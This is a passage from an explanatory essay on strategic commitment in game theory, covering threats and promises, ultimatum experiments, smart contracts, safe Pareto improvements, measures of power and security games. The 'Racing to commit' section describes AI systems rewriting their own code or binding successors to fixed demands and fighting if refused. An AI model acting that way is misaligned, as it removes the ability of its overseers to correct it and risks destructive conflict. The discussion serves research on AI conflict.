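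A leader could also rely on a promise alone. After L it would play T, as it would without any commitment, and after R it would play B. The follower then gets 1 from either column, and plays R if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The table compares this promise with the even mix and with a pure threat, which omits the small chance of B.

| | Leader's payoff if the follower plays R | Leader's payoff if the follower plays L anyway | Follower's payoff from R |
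|---|---|---|---|
| Promise: T after L, B after R | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Even mix, whatever the follower does | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Threat: B after L, T after R | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The leader has to carry out the threat only when the follower doesn't comply, but has to keep the promise every time the follower does. If the follower complies by playing R half the time, all three commitments give the leader 2.5. The threat is the best of the three if the follower complies more often than that, and the worst if it complies less often.

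In theory, a threat that is certain to work can be as large as the leader likes. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, describe a game in which a first agent can give a coin to a second, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitment, the first agent keeps the coin, since the second would never destroy the world over it. If the second agent can commit to annihilation unless it receives the coin, the first hands it over. The second agent never has to carry out the threat if the first is certain to give in. But if there is any chance that the first agent will refuse, the threat is not worth making, because it risks annihilation for a coin.

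### Paying for outcomes

Many promises are offers of money, like those in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's model. To get the follower to choose an action, the leader has to pay the difference between the follower's payoffs from that action and from its best alternative. In the two-by-two game, a leader committed to T would have to pay the follower 1 to play R and would keep 3. Committing to the even mix gives the leader 3.5 without any payment.

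Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a game in which the leader needs both a mixture and a payment.

| | Left | Right | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Top** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, −2 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and the leader gets 0. The leader wants the follower to play Left. Mixing in some Top makes Middle less attractive, but the follower always likes Right at least as much as Left, and strictly more if the leader plays Bottom with any positive probability. The leader could commit to Bottom and pay the follower 2 for playing Left, but the payment would use up its whole gain.

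The best combination is to play Top one time in three and pay the follower 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. The follower's expected payoff is then ⅔ from every column. If it breaks the tie by playing Left, the leader gets −1 a third of the time and 2 − 1 = 1 the rest of the time, an average of ⅓.

A leader with a full response rule could get 2 by playing Bottom after Left and Top after anything else. The follower would get 0 from Left or Right and −2 from Middle, so a tiny extra payment would be enough to make it choose Left. The follower would then get almost nothing instead of ⅔. A leader that can threaten can push the follower below its best-response payoff against the announced strategy, but a leader that relies on payments can't, because payments only add to what the follower gets.

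Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare their model to a company that sets its general policies and pay scales, and to a government that combines regulation with subsidies. With one follower, an extension of the method for finding the best mixture can quickly find the best combination of mixture and payments. With two followers who respond to each other as well as to the leader, the problem is NP-hard even if the leader has only one action and so chooses only the payments.

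### How people respond

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A follower who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the first player should offer the smallest unit and keep the rest.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested a closely related game on students in Copenhagen. The first player demanded some share of 100 points, worth about $3.60. The second player saw this demand before making one. If the demands came to more than 100, both got nothing, so the second player could reject the first player's demand by asking for more than was left. The students played 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each. In theory, the first player should demand 99 or 100.

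The first players demanded 60 on average. They earned 48.9 and the second players earned 34.6, and the remaining 16.5 points were lost because the demands were incompatible. The first players did better than their partners but slightly worse than they would have if both had always asked for 50.

Larger demands were refused more often. The table's first two columns give Poulsen and Roos's approximate figures, and the other columns are calculated from them.

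| First player's demand | Second players who refused | First player's average earnings | Refusal rate that would reduce this to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 22% | 51 | 23% |
| 70 | 32% | 48 | 29% |
| 75 | 35% | 49 | 33% |
| 80 | 70% | 24 | 38% |

Up to a demand of 75, people refused at almost exactly the rate that removes any gain from asking for more than half. This could happen without anyone intending it, simply because some people mind unequal shares more than others.

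Followers in the duopoly can also punish a leader while giving up much less profit than the leader does. If firm 1 produces 60 and firm 2 produces 40 instead of its best response of 30, firm 2's profit falls by 100 and firm 1's by 600. People also don't always try to lead in such markets. Poulsen and Roos discuss an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann in which each firm could choose its output in an early or a late period. Choosing early was better whatever the other firm did, but a substantial share of participants waited. The experimenters suggested that some disliked unequal profits and others wanted to see what their rival would do. Poulsen and Roos add that the value of committing may be harder to grasp in a duopoly, where players also have to learn how outputs determine profits.

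### Is refusal irrational?

A person who turns down 20 points gives up money, but that is irrational only if money is all they care about. If they would rather have nothing than accept an insulting share, they are best responding to their own payoffs, and a leader who expected them to accept has misjudged those payoffs.

Refusal can also work as a response rule. If the first player knows in advance that the second will refuse anything less than 40, the best demand is 60. The second player then profits from being willing to refuse, even though each refusal would lose them money. This willingness is a commitment only if it is fixed and the first player knows about it. In Copenhagen, the first players met a new partner each round and could only guess how that partner would react. They could learn how often people in general refused, so a second player benefited from other people's refusals more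 than from their own.

Another part of the experiment suggests that refusal is a rather weak commitment. Poulsen and Roos let some second players decide, before the first player made a demand, whether to see it, and told the first player the decision. A second player who chose not to look could no longer respond to a large demand by settling for what was left, so the two were in effect choosing at the same time. The first players then asked for exactly half in 90% of cases, and the second players earned 46.3, compared with 31.2 for those who chose to look.

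Second players would have had little to gain by not looking if their willingness to refuse had been a full commitment. They took a while to see the advantage, and the share who chose not to look rose from under 40% at first to more than 85% by the end. When the first player couldn't see this choice, only 18% on average chose not to look, and they earned just 21.4 because the first players still demanded about 60.

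### When both sides can bind themselves

So far only one agent has been able to commit to a rule. Landis and Schwartzbach study absolute commitments, which are irrevocable and can depend on what other agents have committed to. They have in mind smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. An agent can't control such a program after deploying it, and on most blockchains anyone can read the code.

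The side that commits first has the advantage, as Britain's letters of last resort illustrate. In these letters, each new prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate deters an enemy who knows about it. But suppose the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister can then order retaliation and bring on an attack, or forbid it and leave Britain vulnerable. If Britain had committed first, it could have threatened to attack any enemy that did not renounce retaliation.

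Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting the players make such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. A game is resilient, for example, if all the players have the same favourite outcome and already reach it in equilibrium. A computer can check resilience efficiently for two players who see every earlier move, but the problem is intractable in general.

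Two schemes for online sales show that resilience is hard to judge by inspection. In both, a smart contract holds the buyer's money until the sale is complete. In the first, the buyer and seller also pay a deposit each, and the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the item with the fingerprint. A buyer who complains about a genuine item loses their deposit, but the seller does not receive it.

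The seller can attack this scheme by committing to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. If the item is worth more to the buyer than the price and deposit together, the buyer does better to comply and give up both. In Landis and Schwartzbach's simplified accounting, the seller's payout is the same as in an honest sale, so they assume a seller who will harm the buyer when it costs nothing. The attack also requires that both sides can commit and that the seller goes first. The scheme is safe if only one of them can commit.

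The second scheme is resilient. It sends disputes to an arbiter who is sometimes wrong, so a seller who forced the buyer into a false complaint might lose the case.

Giving more players the power to commit does not reliably protect the victim of a threat. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a three-player game in which one player threatens a second, and a third can cancel the threat with a threat of its own. This works only if the third player commits before the others. If it commits last, it will have to carry out its threat, and the others know it won't want to.

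### Racing to commit

If the first to commit wins, everyone has a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before they have learned much about the others. Writers on AI safety call this a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before finding out that the demands are incompatible. Schelling's bargainers by letter could also commit to incompatible demands, but a machine might be able to bind itself more easily, by changing its own code or building a successor that must follow fixed instructions.

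Agents may come into conflict even if they commit only to resisting unfair treatment. For example, two agents could each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness slightly differently. Each would then punish the other for a request that the other considers fair.

A race to commit first requires agents that give in to whoever has already committed. An agent can remove the incentive to race by refusing excessive demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If half is fair and someone demands 60%, it can accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The other side then expects a little less than 50% and would have done better asking for half. The agent never has to commit to refusing every time, and the other side gains nothing by committing earlier. This is close to how the Copenhagen students behaved as a group. But the agent has to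 make its policy known and stick to it, and it needs a standard of fairness. Where standards differ, agents that follow this policy will still sometimes end up with nothing.

There is also no general agreement on how to choose such a standard. Folk theorems in game theory show that agents who can make their commitments depend on each other's can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that this leaves open which outcome the agents will agree on. In Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, both may expect to win. Neither will then see tossing a coin to decide who swerves as an improvement. A driver who doesn't expect to win also has a reason to claim otherwise.

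### Making conflict cheaper

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes agreements that do not require the parties to settle who should win. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The improvement is safe if this holds however the original game would have gone.

In their example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert and appoint representatives to decide what to do. Each representative can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. A country without an army can be invaded by one that has an army, so both arm. The payoffs are then as follows.

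| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without armies the payoffs would be the same, except that two conflicting demands would give each country 1 instead of causing a war. So the countries agree to tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat two unarmed demands as if they gave each country −3. The representatives face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices, but if both demand the desert, there is no war.

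Suppose the representatives play the symmetric equilibrium, in which each makes a demand a quarter of the time. Under the original instructions, war breaks out one time in sixteen and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The countries can see that they gain without knowing these odds, because every outcome is at least as good as the one it replaces.

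Each country has to make its instruction depend on the other giving the same one. Otherwise either could gain by sending an army against an unarmed neighbour. The agreement therefore relies on response rules, though neither country is the leader.

It also requires each country to verify what the other's representative is trying to achieve, which is difficult if the representative is a person or a committee. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) suggests a method that relies only on promises about visible behaviour. Two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can assert its claim by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets −10, and if neither does, each gets 2. Both may expect to get the 5, but no single agreement can give 5 to each.

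The countries instead write "navy" or "announcement" on slips of paper and reveal them together. They promise in advance to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each combination of slips. These lotteries turn every payoff v of the original game into 0.6v + 2. A country that would have won 5 still gets 5, and the loser gets 2 instead of 0. If both write "announcement", each gets 3.2. If both write "navy", each gets −4 on average, because they fight half the time and make peaceful announcements otherwise. The countries still have to be willing to fight, but anyone can check whether they keep their promises.

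Whether such agreements are possible in a given game depends on what the players can commit to. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting the players promise each other payments made these agreements substantially more common and more valuable.

Safe Pareto improvements reduce the harm from incompatible commitments, but they don't remove the advantage of committing first. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards this as a strength, because neither side has to give up bargaining power. But each side may still refuse to take part, because it fears that the other will demand more once conflict is less harmful. The two may also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers computer programs that bargain as they otherwise would and renegotiate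 only if the result is inefficient. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each prefers to use such a program.

The organisation thinks advanced AIs would probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without prompting, but worries that hasty commitments could rule them out. For example, if an AI binds its successor to demand 60% whatever happens, and to fight if refused, the successor cannot replace the fight with something less destructive.

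## In what sense is the leader's advantage power over the follower?

A leader's commitment changes what the follower does. The leader usually gains from this, and the follower sometimes loses. Writers on power disagree about which of these effects matters, and the answer affects how much power the leader appears to have, even in the two-by-two game.

### Definitions of power over someone

For the political scientist Robert Dahl, writing in 1957, A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, sets out the formula that goes with this definition. Take an act w by A and a response x by B. The amount of A's power is then

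P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

A's power over B is 1 if B always does x when A does w and never does it otherwise, and 0 if B is equally likely to do x either way. *Power Analysis and World Politics* treats power as a type of causation and adds that one has to specify who influences whom, and with respect to what. For instance, the leading firm in von Stackelberg's market has power over its rival's output, but not necessarily over its rival's wages or research.

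The economist John Harsanyi thought that the change in B's behaviour was not enough to measure A's power. *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (Harsanyi, 1962) adds the cost of A's power, which is what A has to give up to acquire or use it, and the strength of that power, which is what B would lose by not complying. Two employers might both get an employee to stay late, one by paying triple wages and the other by giving a disapproving look. Dahl's formula gives them the same power, but it costs the second employer much less.

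Neither definition requires A to benefit. De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, compares several definitions and notes that most leave out the direction of the change. An exception is the economist Samuel Bowles's definition, under which it is sufficient for power that A can further its own interests by imposing or threatening sanctions that affect what B does, while B cannot do the same to A. De Luca also separates potential power, the ability to make promises and threats, from actual power, the resulting change in B.

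In the two-by-two game, the follower plays L without commitment. It switches to R if the leader commits to B, to an even mix of T and B, or to a response rule that threatens B after L. Dahl's formula therefore gives the leader a power of 1 in all three cases. Only the response rule clearly meets Bowles's condition. A leader committed to B whatever happens is not punishing the follower for playing L, although this commitment reduces the follower's payoff for L from 1 to 0, just as the response rule does.

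The asymmetry that Bowles describes can have different sources. In the two-by-two game, the follower already gets its highest payoff without commitment, so it would gain nothing from being able to commit. In the duopoly, either firm would earn 1,800 by committing first, and only the rules about who can commit make one of them the leader.

### Commitment as a visible intervention

To apply Dahl's formula, we need to know what the follower would have done otherwise. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) offer a way to work this out in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*. A causal game is a diagram with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows that show what depends on what. Each decision also has a node for the player's policy, which is the probability that the player chooses each action. When two players choose at the same time, each one's best policy depends on the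 other's, so arrows run both ways between their policies.

Mishra and colleagues model commitment as an intervention on the leader's policy. An intervention sets a node to some value and overrides whatever normally determines it, so the leader's policy no longer depends on the follower's. The follower's policy still depends on the leader's, and the follower adapts if it can see the intervention.

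Their example is the two-by-two game with one change, which is that the follower gets 2 rather than 1 at BR.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the leader visibly sets its policy to B, the follower switches from L to R and the leader gets 3. If the leader secretly sets it to B, the follower keeps playing L and the leader gets 1, so the follower switches only because it sees the commitment. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 instead of 1, but 2 is what the leader gets from T against L.)

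A leader that treated the follower as a fixed part of the environment would miss this. Because the follower has always played L, the leader would expect to get 1 from B and so would never commit. That prediction is correct only if the follower doesn't see the leader's change of policy.

One could also set the follower's action to R directly. The leader would then play T and get 4, while the follower would get 0. Dahl's formula doesn't distinguish this from commitment, because the follower plays R in both cases. But under commitment the follower plays R because R is its best response, and it would stop if its payoffs changed enough. Mishra and colleagues discuss a similar intervention, in which a designer who wants a firm's hiring policy not to depend on applicants' choices about university forces the firm to reject everyone. They consider this somewhat contrary to the spirit of mechanism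 design, which tries to bring about good results while letting people make their own rational choices.

For the leader, though, a threat can be almost as good as direct control. In either version of the game, the leader can use a response rule to get a payoff as close to 4 as it likes. But if the follower has a safer option, a threat can't push it as far as force could.

Since the follower responds to what it sees, a false display can also change its behaviour. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each go to jail for one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. A designer makes Alice believe that both would go free if both cooperated. The designer can change the sentences and tell only her, or announce the change to her and then secretly reverse it, and she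 has the same information either way. Mishra and colleagues suppose that she then cooperates half the time while Bob still defects, which raises the expected total sentence from 4 years to 4.5.

A leader in the two-by-two game could similarly pretend to commit to B, wait for the follower to play R, and then play T. This would count as power under Dahl's formula, but the leader would have gained it by deception, not commitment.

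### Measures that disagree

The next table uses the original game, in which the follower gets 1 from BR. Gains and losses are relative to simultaneous choice, where the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. The response rule combines the threat of B after L with a tiny chance of B after R.

| | Follower's action | Leader's gain | Follower's loss | Follower's cost of not complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
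| Simultaneous choice | L | | | |
| Leader commits to B | L changes to R | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leader commits to an even mix | L changes to R | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leader commits to a response rule | L changes to R | about 2 | about 1 | about 0 |

If power is the change in the follower's action, all the commitments are equally powerful. If it is the leader's gain, the response rule is about twice as powerful as committing to B. If it is the follower's loss, a leader that commits to B has no power, even though it profits from getting the follower to switch.

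The last column shows what Harsanyi calls the strength of the leader's power, and it ranks the commitments in a different order. A follower facing B would lose one point by playing L, while a follower facing the even mix would lose nothing. If the leader plays T with probability p, where p is at most one half, the follower gets 1 − p from R and p from L. The strength is therefore 1 − 2p, while the leader's payoff is 3 + p, so each extra point of strength lowers the leader's payoff by half a point. A leader that wants the largest gain will use as little strength as possible, which leaves it no margin if it has misjudged the follower's payoffs.

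Although the measures disagree, a positive value of commitment implies that the leader has power over the follower in Dahl's sense. If a leader earns more by committing to an action or a mixture than it did in a Nash equilibrium, the follower must have changed its behaviour. The leader was already best responding to the follower in that equilibrium, so it could not have earned more if the follower had kept doing the same thing.

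More power over the follower does not always mean more profit for the leader. In von Stackelberg's market, firm 1, the leader, earns the most by committing to 60 units, which makes firm 2 cut its output from 40 to 30. If firm 1 committed to 120 units, firm 2 would produce nothing and lose its entire profit of 1,600. The larger commitment gives firm 1 more power over firm 2, whether we measure power by the cut in firm 2's output or by its lost profit. But firm 1 would also earn nothing, so it would be better off not committing at all.

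The leader's gain is also a poor guide to how the follower fares. The leading firm gained 200 whether the firms chose outputs or prices, but its rival lost 700 when they chose outputs and gained 900 when they chose prices.

Riker found similar conflicts when he compared five formal definitions of power. He calls some of them ego-oriented because they concern a person's ability to get what they want. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, for example, measure a voter's power by the chance of casting the vote that completes a winning majority. Other-oriented definitions concern what one person can do to another. The clearest example is Georg Karlsson's, which assumes that B does the best it can and measures A's power by the difference between the highest and lowest reward that A can then leave B with.

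Under Karlsson's definition, a leader that can commit only to single actions has no power in the two-by-two game, because the follower gets a payoff of 1 whether the leader picks T or B. If the leader can mix, it can set the follower's payoff anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so its power is 0.5. If it can commit to response rules, its power is 1.

Riker doubted that a more general definition could reconcile these ideas, because the quantities they measure can move in opposite directions. For example, someone's ability to punish others may provoke them into uniting against him, so that he loses control over events.

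De Luca gives an extreme case in which power over someone's welfare involves no change in their behaviour. In his Lutheran Game, God decides whether a man is saved, which is worth 100 to the man, or damned, which is worth −100. The man has no choice to make, so God can't change what he does. Dahl's formula therefore can't assign God any power over him, but by De Luca's measure of potential power God's power over him is total.

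Balzer (1992) argues in *Game Theory and Power Theory* that the two approaches are incommensurable. At least in these small games, however, one can calculate what each definition implies, though it is difficult to decide which of the resulting numbers to call power.

### Power as the influence of preferences

A player can do well without having any influence. In an example from *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023), player 1 receives a whole cake with probability 0.9 and the game ends. Otherwise player 2 proposes a division, and if player 1 rejects it, neither gets anything. In equilibrium, player 2 proposes to keep everything and player 1 accepts.

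Player 1 can therefore expect 90% of the cake. But if player 1 had wanted player 2 to have the whole cake, the result would have been the same. Görlach and Motz conclude that player 1 has no power, because its preferences don't affect the outcome. Player 2 has all the power, though it can expect only 10% of the cake.

To turn this idea into a number, they compare the actual outcome with what would happen if both players had the same preferences. Write v₁ and v₂ for the players' actual payoffs. Let a₁ and a₂ be what the players would get, by their own original standards, if both acted on player 1's preferences, and let b₁ and b₂ be what they would get if both acted on player 2's. Then

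power of player 1 = ½ × [(v₁ − b₁)/(a₁ − b₁) + (b₂ − v₂)/(b₂ − a₂)].

The first fraction measures how far player 1 gets from player 2's preferred outcome toward its own. The second measures how much player 2 has to give up of its possible gain. In the cake example, v₁ and b₁ are both 0.9, and v₂ and b₂ are both 0.1, so both fractions are zero. The two players' powers always add up to 1.

Görlach and Motz derive the formula from four requirements.

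- A player whose preferences alone determine the outcome has a power of 1.
- A player whose preferences never matter has a power of 0.
- If the players openly draw lots to decide which of two games to play, a player's power is the average of its power in each, weighted by the odds. (This applies only if a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are the same in both games.)
- If both players achieve the same fraction of their possible gain, each has a power of ½.

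They prove that, for two players, this is the only formula that meets all four conditions. They also liken it to the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the ability to impose one's will despite resistance.

The measure gives plausible results for von Stackelberg's firms. If both firms acted on firm 1's preferences, firm 1 would earn the monopoly profit of 3,600 and firm 2 would earn nothing. If both acted on firm 2's preferences, these profits would be reversed. When the firms choose at the same time and earn 1,600 each, each has a power of 0.5. When firm 1 leads and the profits are 1,800 and 900, firm 1's power is ½ × (0.5 + 0.75), or 0.625. If firm 1 can threaten to flood the market, it earns 3,600 and has a power of 1.

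The original two-by-two game is less suitable because the follower likes TL and BR equally, and the measure requires a definite outcome when both players have the follower's preferences. Mishra and colleagues' version has no such tie. The follower's favourite outcome is BR and the leader's is TR, which gives the following results.

| What the leader can commit to | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Leader's power |
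|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions (it picks B) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixtures (it plays T two times in three) | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Response rules | about 4 | about 0 | about 1 |

A leader that commits to B gets the follower to switch to R and gains 1, yet it has no power on this measure. A leader with the follower's preferences would also have committed to B, because the result is the follower's favorite outcome, so the leader's own preferences make no difference. If the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, it takes some of the follower's payoff for itself, and its power becomes positive.

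One weakness of the measure is that it compares a player's preferences with only one alternative, the other player's preferences. Suppose player 1 in the cake game would rather have nothing than accept an insulting share, as some of Poulsen and Roos's students in Copenhagen apparently did. Player 2 would then have to offer a decent slice. Player 1's preferences can therefore affect the outcome, but the formula assigns zero power to a player 1 who only wants cake.

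### Does the follower have power too?

The leader in the original two-by-two game plays B half the time because the follower would otherwise play L. If the follower always played R, the leader would always play T. So the follower, too, gets the leader to do something it would not otherwise do. A more demanding follower changes the leader's play more. The leader has to play B three times in four to get the second type of follower in the earlier example to play R.

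The follower can influence the leader in this way without acting, as long as the leader knows its payoffs and must take them into account. Dahl's formula doesn't capture this influence, since it compares what happens when someone acts with what happens when they don't. Görlach and Motz's measure does, because it depends on preferences.

Riker thought that definitions of power diverge because they rest on different ideas of cause. In everyday speech, a cause is like a recipe. We say that heat makes iron glow because we can make iron glow by heating it. In this sense, the leader's commitment causes the follower to play R. Scientists often mean a full set of conditions that are necessary and sufficient for the result. These would include the follower's payoffs, without which the commitment would not have worked. Riker observes that a recipe treats everything we don't manipulate as fixed. For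 example, someone who explains a price rise by a monopolist's cut in supply takes demand for the product as given.

Karlsson's measure also applies in both directions. By switching from L to R, the follower can raise the leader's payoff from 2 to 4, while a leader that can mix can move the follower's payoff only between 0.5 and 1. The leader therefore depends on the follower for its gain, though the sizes of these ranges can't be compared to tell how much more powerful one player is, because the two players' payoffs are not in the same units. Harsanyi develops a separate measure for situations where both sides can exert pressure.

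The follower's influence depends heavily on what happens if it refuses. Görlach and Motz describe two players who have to agree on a point on a line. Player 1's ideal is 1, player 2's is 2, and each wants the point as close as possible to their own ideal. Player 1 makes a single offer, and if player 2 rejects it, the point stays at 2.5. Since 2.5 is half a unit from player 2's ideal, player 2 accepts anything from 1.5 to 2.5. Player 1 therefore offers 1.5, and each has a power of ½.

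If the point were to stay at 3 instead, player 2 would accept anything from 1 upward, so player 1 would get its ideal and have a power of 1. If it were to stay at 2, player 2 would reject everything else, and player 1 would have no power. In all three cases, player 1 moves first and player 2 has the final say.

Görlach and Motz found the same pattern when they estimated a model of European Union lawmaking, using data on legislative proposals from 2009 to 2019. They conclude that influence there depends mostly on the right to veto. The Parliament has more influence than either the Commission or the Council of Ministers alone. But the Commission and the Council often want similar things, and together they have far more influence than the Parliament, because the existing law suits them better and they lose less by vetoing a proposal.

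*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a follower that can overrule the leader. A visually impaired handler proposes a movement, and a guide dog obeys or refuses. The handler can recognise movements that lead to the goal but, unlike the dog, can't tell which of the others are harmful. The dog gets 1 for refusing a harmful movement and loses 1 for refusing any other. Hornig and Mirsky note that leaders usually have the advantage in games of this kind, but here the dog makes the final decision, which seems to give it more control over the outcome.

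Hornig and Mirsky's analysis mostly favours the handler. The dog would like to reach a "safety trap", a set of situations from which no safe movement leads to the goal, because there it could collect points forever by refusing harmful proposals. But if the handler keeps proposing a movement that reaches the goal, the dog loses a point each time it refuses, so it does better to obey. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the handler gets to the goal whenever a safe route exists.

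This result depends on the payoffs that Hornig and Mirsky give the dog. If the dog lost nothing by refusing harmless movements, the handler could not pressure it by persisting. The dog also has real control when the handler knows of no movement that reaches the goal, because the handler then relies on it to refuse anything dangerous.

Moving last gives the follower control only if it can also refuse without losing much or has committed in advance to refusing.

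### When the follower is glad to be led

In some games, the follower would welcome the leader's commitment because it benefits both players. In Mishra and colleagues' version of the game, committing to B raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3 and the follower's from 1 to 2. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a passenger who commits to a high claim raises both passengers' payoffs from $2 to almost $100.

Dahl's definition counts the leader's advantage as power over the follower even when commitment helps the follower. If power were the ability to make someone worse off, the leader would have none in these cases, or even a negative amount. There is a good reason to include them, because the leader still decides what happens and may not stop at what suits both. A leader that can commit to B, which gives the follower 2, may also be able to commit to playing T two times in three, which gives the follower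 only 0.67, less than the 1 it gets when nobody commits. The leader prefers the mixture because it gets 3.67 rather than 3.

De Luca's distinction between potential and actual power helps in such cases, because a leader may benefit the follower today and still be able to harm it tomorrow. The follower's current payoff is the same whether the leader can commit only to B or can also commit to mixtures but chooses not to. The second leader has more potential power, and its follower is less secure.

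Not every loss to the follower is a result of power, and outcomes alone are weak evidence of power. In Görlach and Motz's example, one country in a military alliance wants a forceful response to an attack, another wants a mild one, and a third wants something in between. If the alliance chooses the middle course, the third country may have dominated the others, or the other two may have compromised.

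### The choice of baseline

Gains, losses and changes in behaviour depend on what we compare them with. So far we have mostly compared outcomes with those under simultaneous choice. De Luca quotes a definition by the economist Randall Bartlett that instead compares them with what would have happened if the first actor had not existed or had not acted. In von Stackelberg's market, firm 2's profit of 900 as a follower counts as a gain or a loss depending on which baseline we use.

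| What firm 2's profit of 900 is compared with | Firm 2's profit in that case | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 floods the market | 0 | 900 more |
| Both firms choose at the same time | 1,600 | 700 less |
| Firm 2 leads | 1,800 | 900 less |
| Firm 1 does not exist | 3,600 | 2,700 less |

The simultaneous game is the right baseline for measuring the effect of commitment, because it keeps the players, actions and payoffs the same and removes only the commitment. The comparison with firm 1's absence mixes this effect with the effect of ordinary competition, which lowers firm 2's profit by 2,000 even if nobody commits. It is more relevant if we want to know how much firm 2 loses from having a rival at all. The comparison with a flooded market shows how much worse firm 1 could make things for firm 2, which is closer to Karlsson's idea of power.

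Even the simultaneous game doesn't always provide a definite baseline. The stag hunt, for example, has two equilibria. If one hunter commits to the stag, the other does the same. Dahl's formula gives the first hunter a power of 1 over the second if they would otherwise have hunted hares, and 0 if they would have hunted the stag anyway. The payoffs and the commitment are identical in both cases, so we can't tell which number is right without knowing what the hunters expected of each other.

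## How do security agencies use commitment against attackers, and does it work?

Police and coast guards rarely have enough people to guard everything, and an attacker can watch their routines before choosing where to strike. Since 2007, several American agencies have used software to schedule guards, modeling the problem as a leader–follower game. The defender leads by committing to a random patrol, and the attacker learns the odds and picks a target. Randomness alone can make a schedule better than a fixed routine, so we have to separate that benefit from any benefit of leading.

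### Guards, targets and coverage

In a security game, an attacker strikes one of several targets, and a defender has too few guards to protect them all. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) give each side two payoffs for each target, one if it is guarded when attacked and one if it isn't. A guard at the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, while guards at other targets don't affect either side's payoff.

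The defender's mixed strategy guards each target i with probability cᵢ, called its coverage probability. The attacker's payoff from striking target i is Gᵢ if it is guarded and Hᵢ if it is not. The attacker therefore expects cᵢGᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)Hᵢ from target i and strikes the target where this is highest.

If each guard can stand at any one target, the defender can achieve any coverage probabilities that add up to no more than the number of guards. This keeps the calculation small. With three guards and eight targets, for example, the defender only has to choose eight probabilities, instead of one for each of the 56 ways to place the guards.

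Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 3 and 1 to the attacker, who gets nothing from a guarded target. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Time the guard spends at the first target | Attacker's payoff from the first target | Attacker's payoff from the second target | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
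| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 3 and 1, and an attack on a guarded target gains nothing. If the guard always stays at the first target, the attacker hits the second and the defender loses 1. If the guard spends three-quarters of the time at the first target and the rest at the second, the two become equally attractive and the expected loss falls to 0.75. A third target worth 0.5 would need no guard, because the attacker can expect to gain 0.75 by attacking either of the others.

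The defender gains this quarter point by randomising and would gain it without moving first. If both sides choose at the same time, the only equilibrium has the same guard schedule and expected loss, and the attacker strikes the second target three-quarters of the time. In any zero-sum game, committing to a mixed strategy gives the leader the same expected payoff as choosing simultaneously.

### What leading adds

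One side's gain doesn't have to equal the other's loss. An attacker might value the publicity from a failed attack, and a defender might dread an attack that the attacker cares little about. Suppose the defender loses 5 if an attack on the second target succeeds, while the attacker still gains only 1.

The defender should still guard the first target three-quarters of the time. In the simultaneous game, the attacker strikes that target five times in eight, and the defender loses 1.875 on average. A defender who leads can guard the first target very slightly less than three-quarters of the time, so that the attacker strictly prefers to strike there. The defender's expected loss is then barely above 0.75. Leading therefore reduces the expected loss by about 1.125, even though the defender guards each target almost as often as in the simultaneous game.

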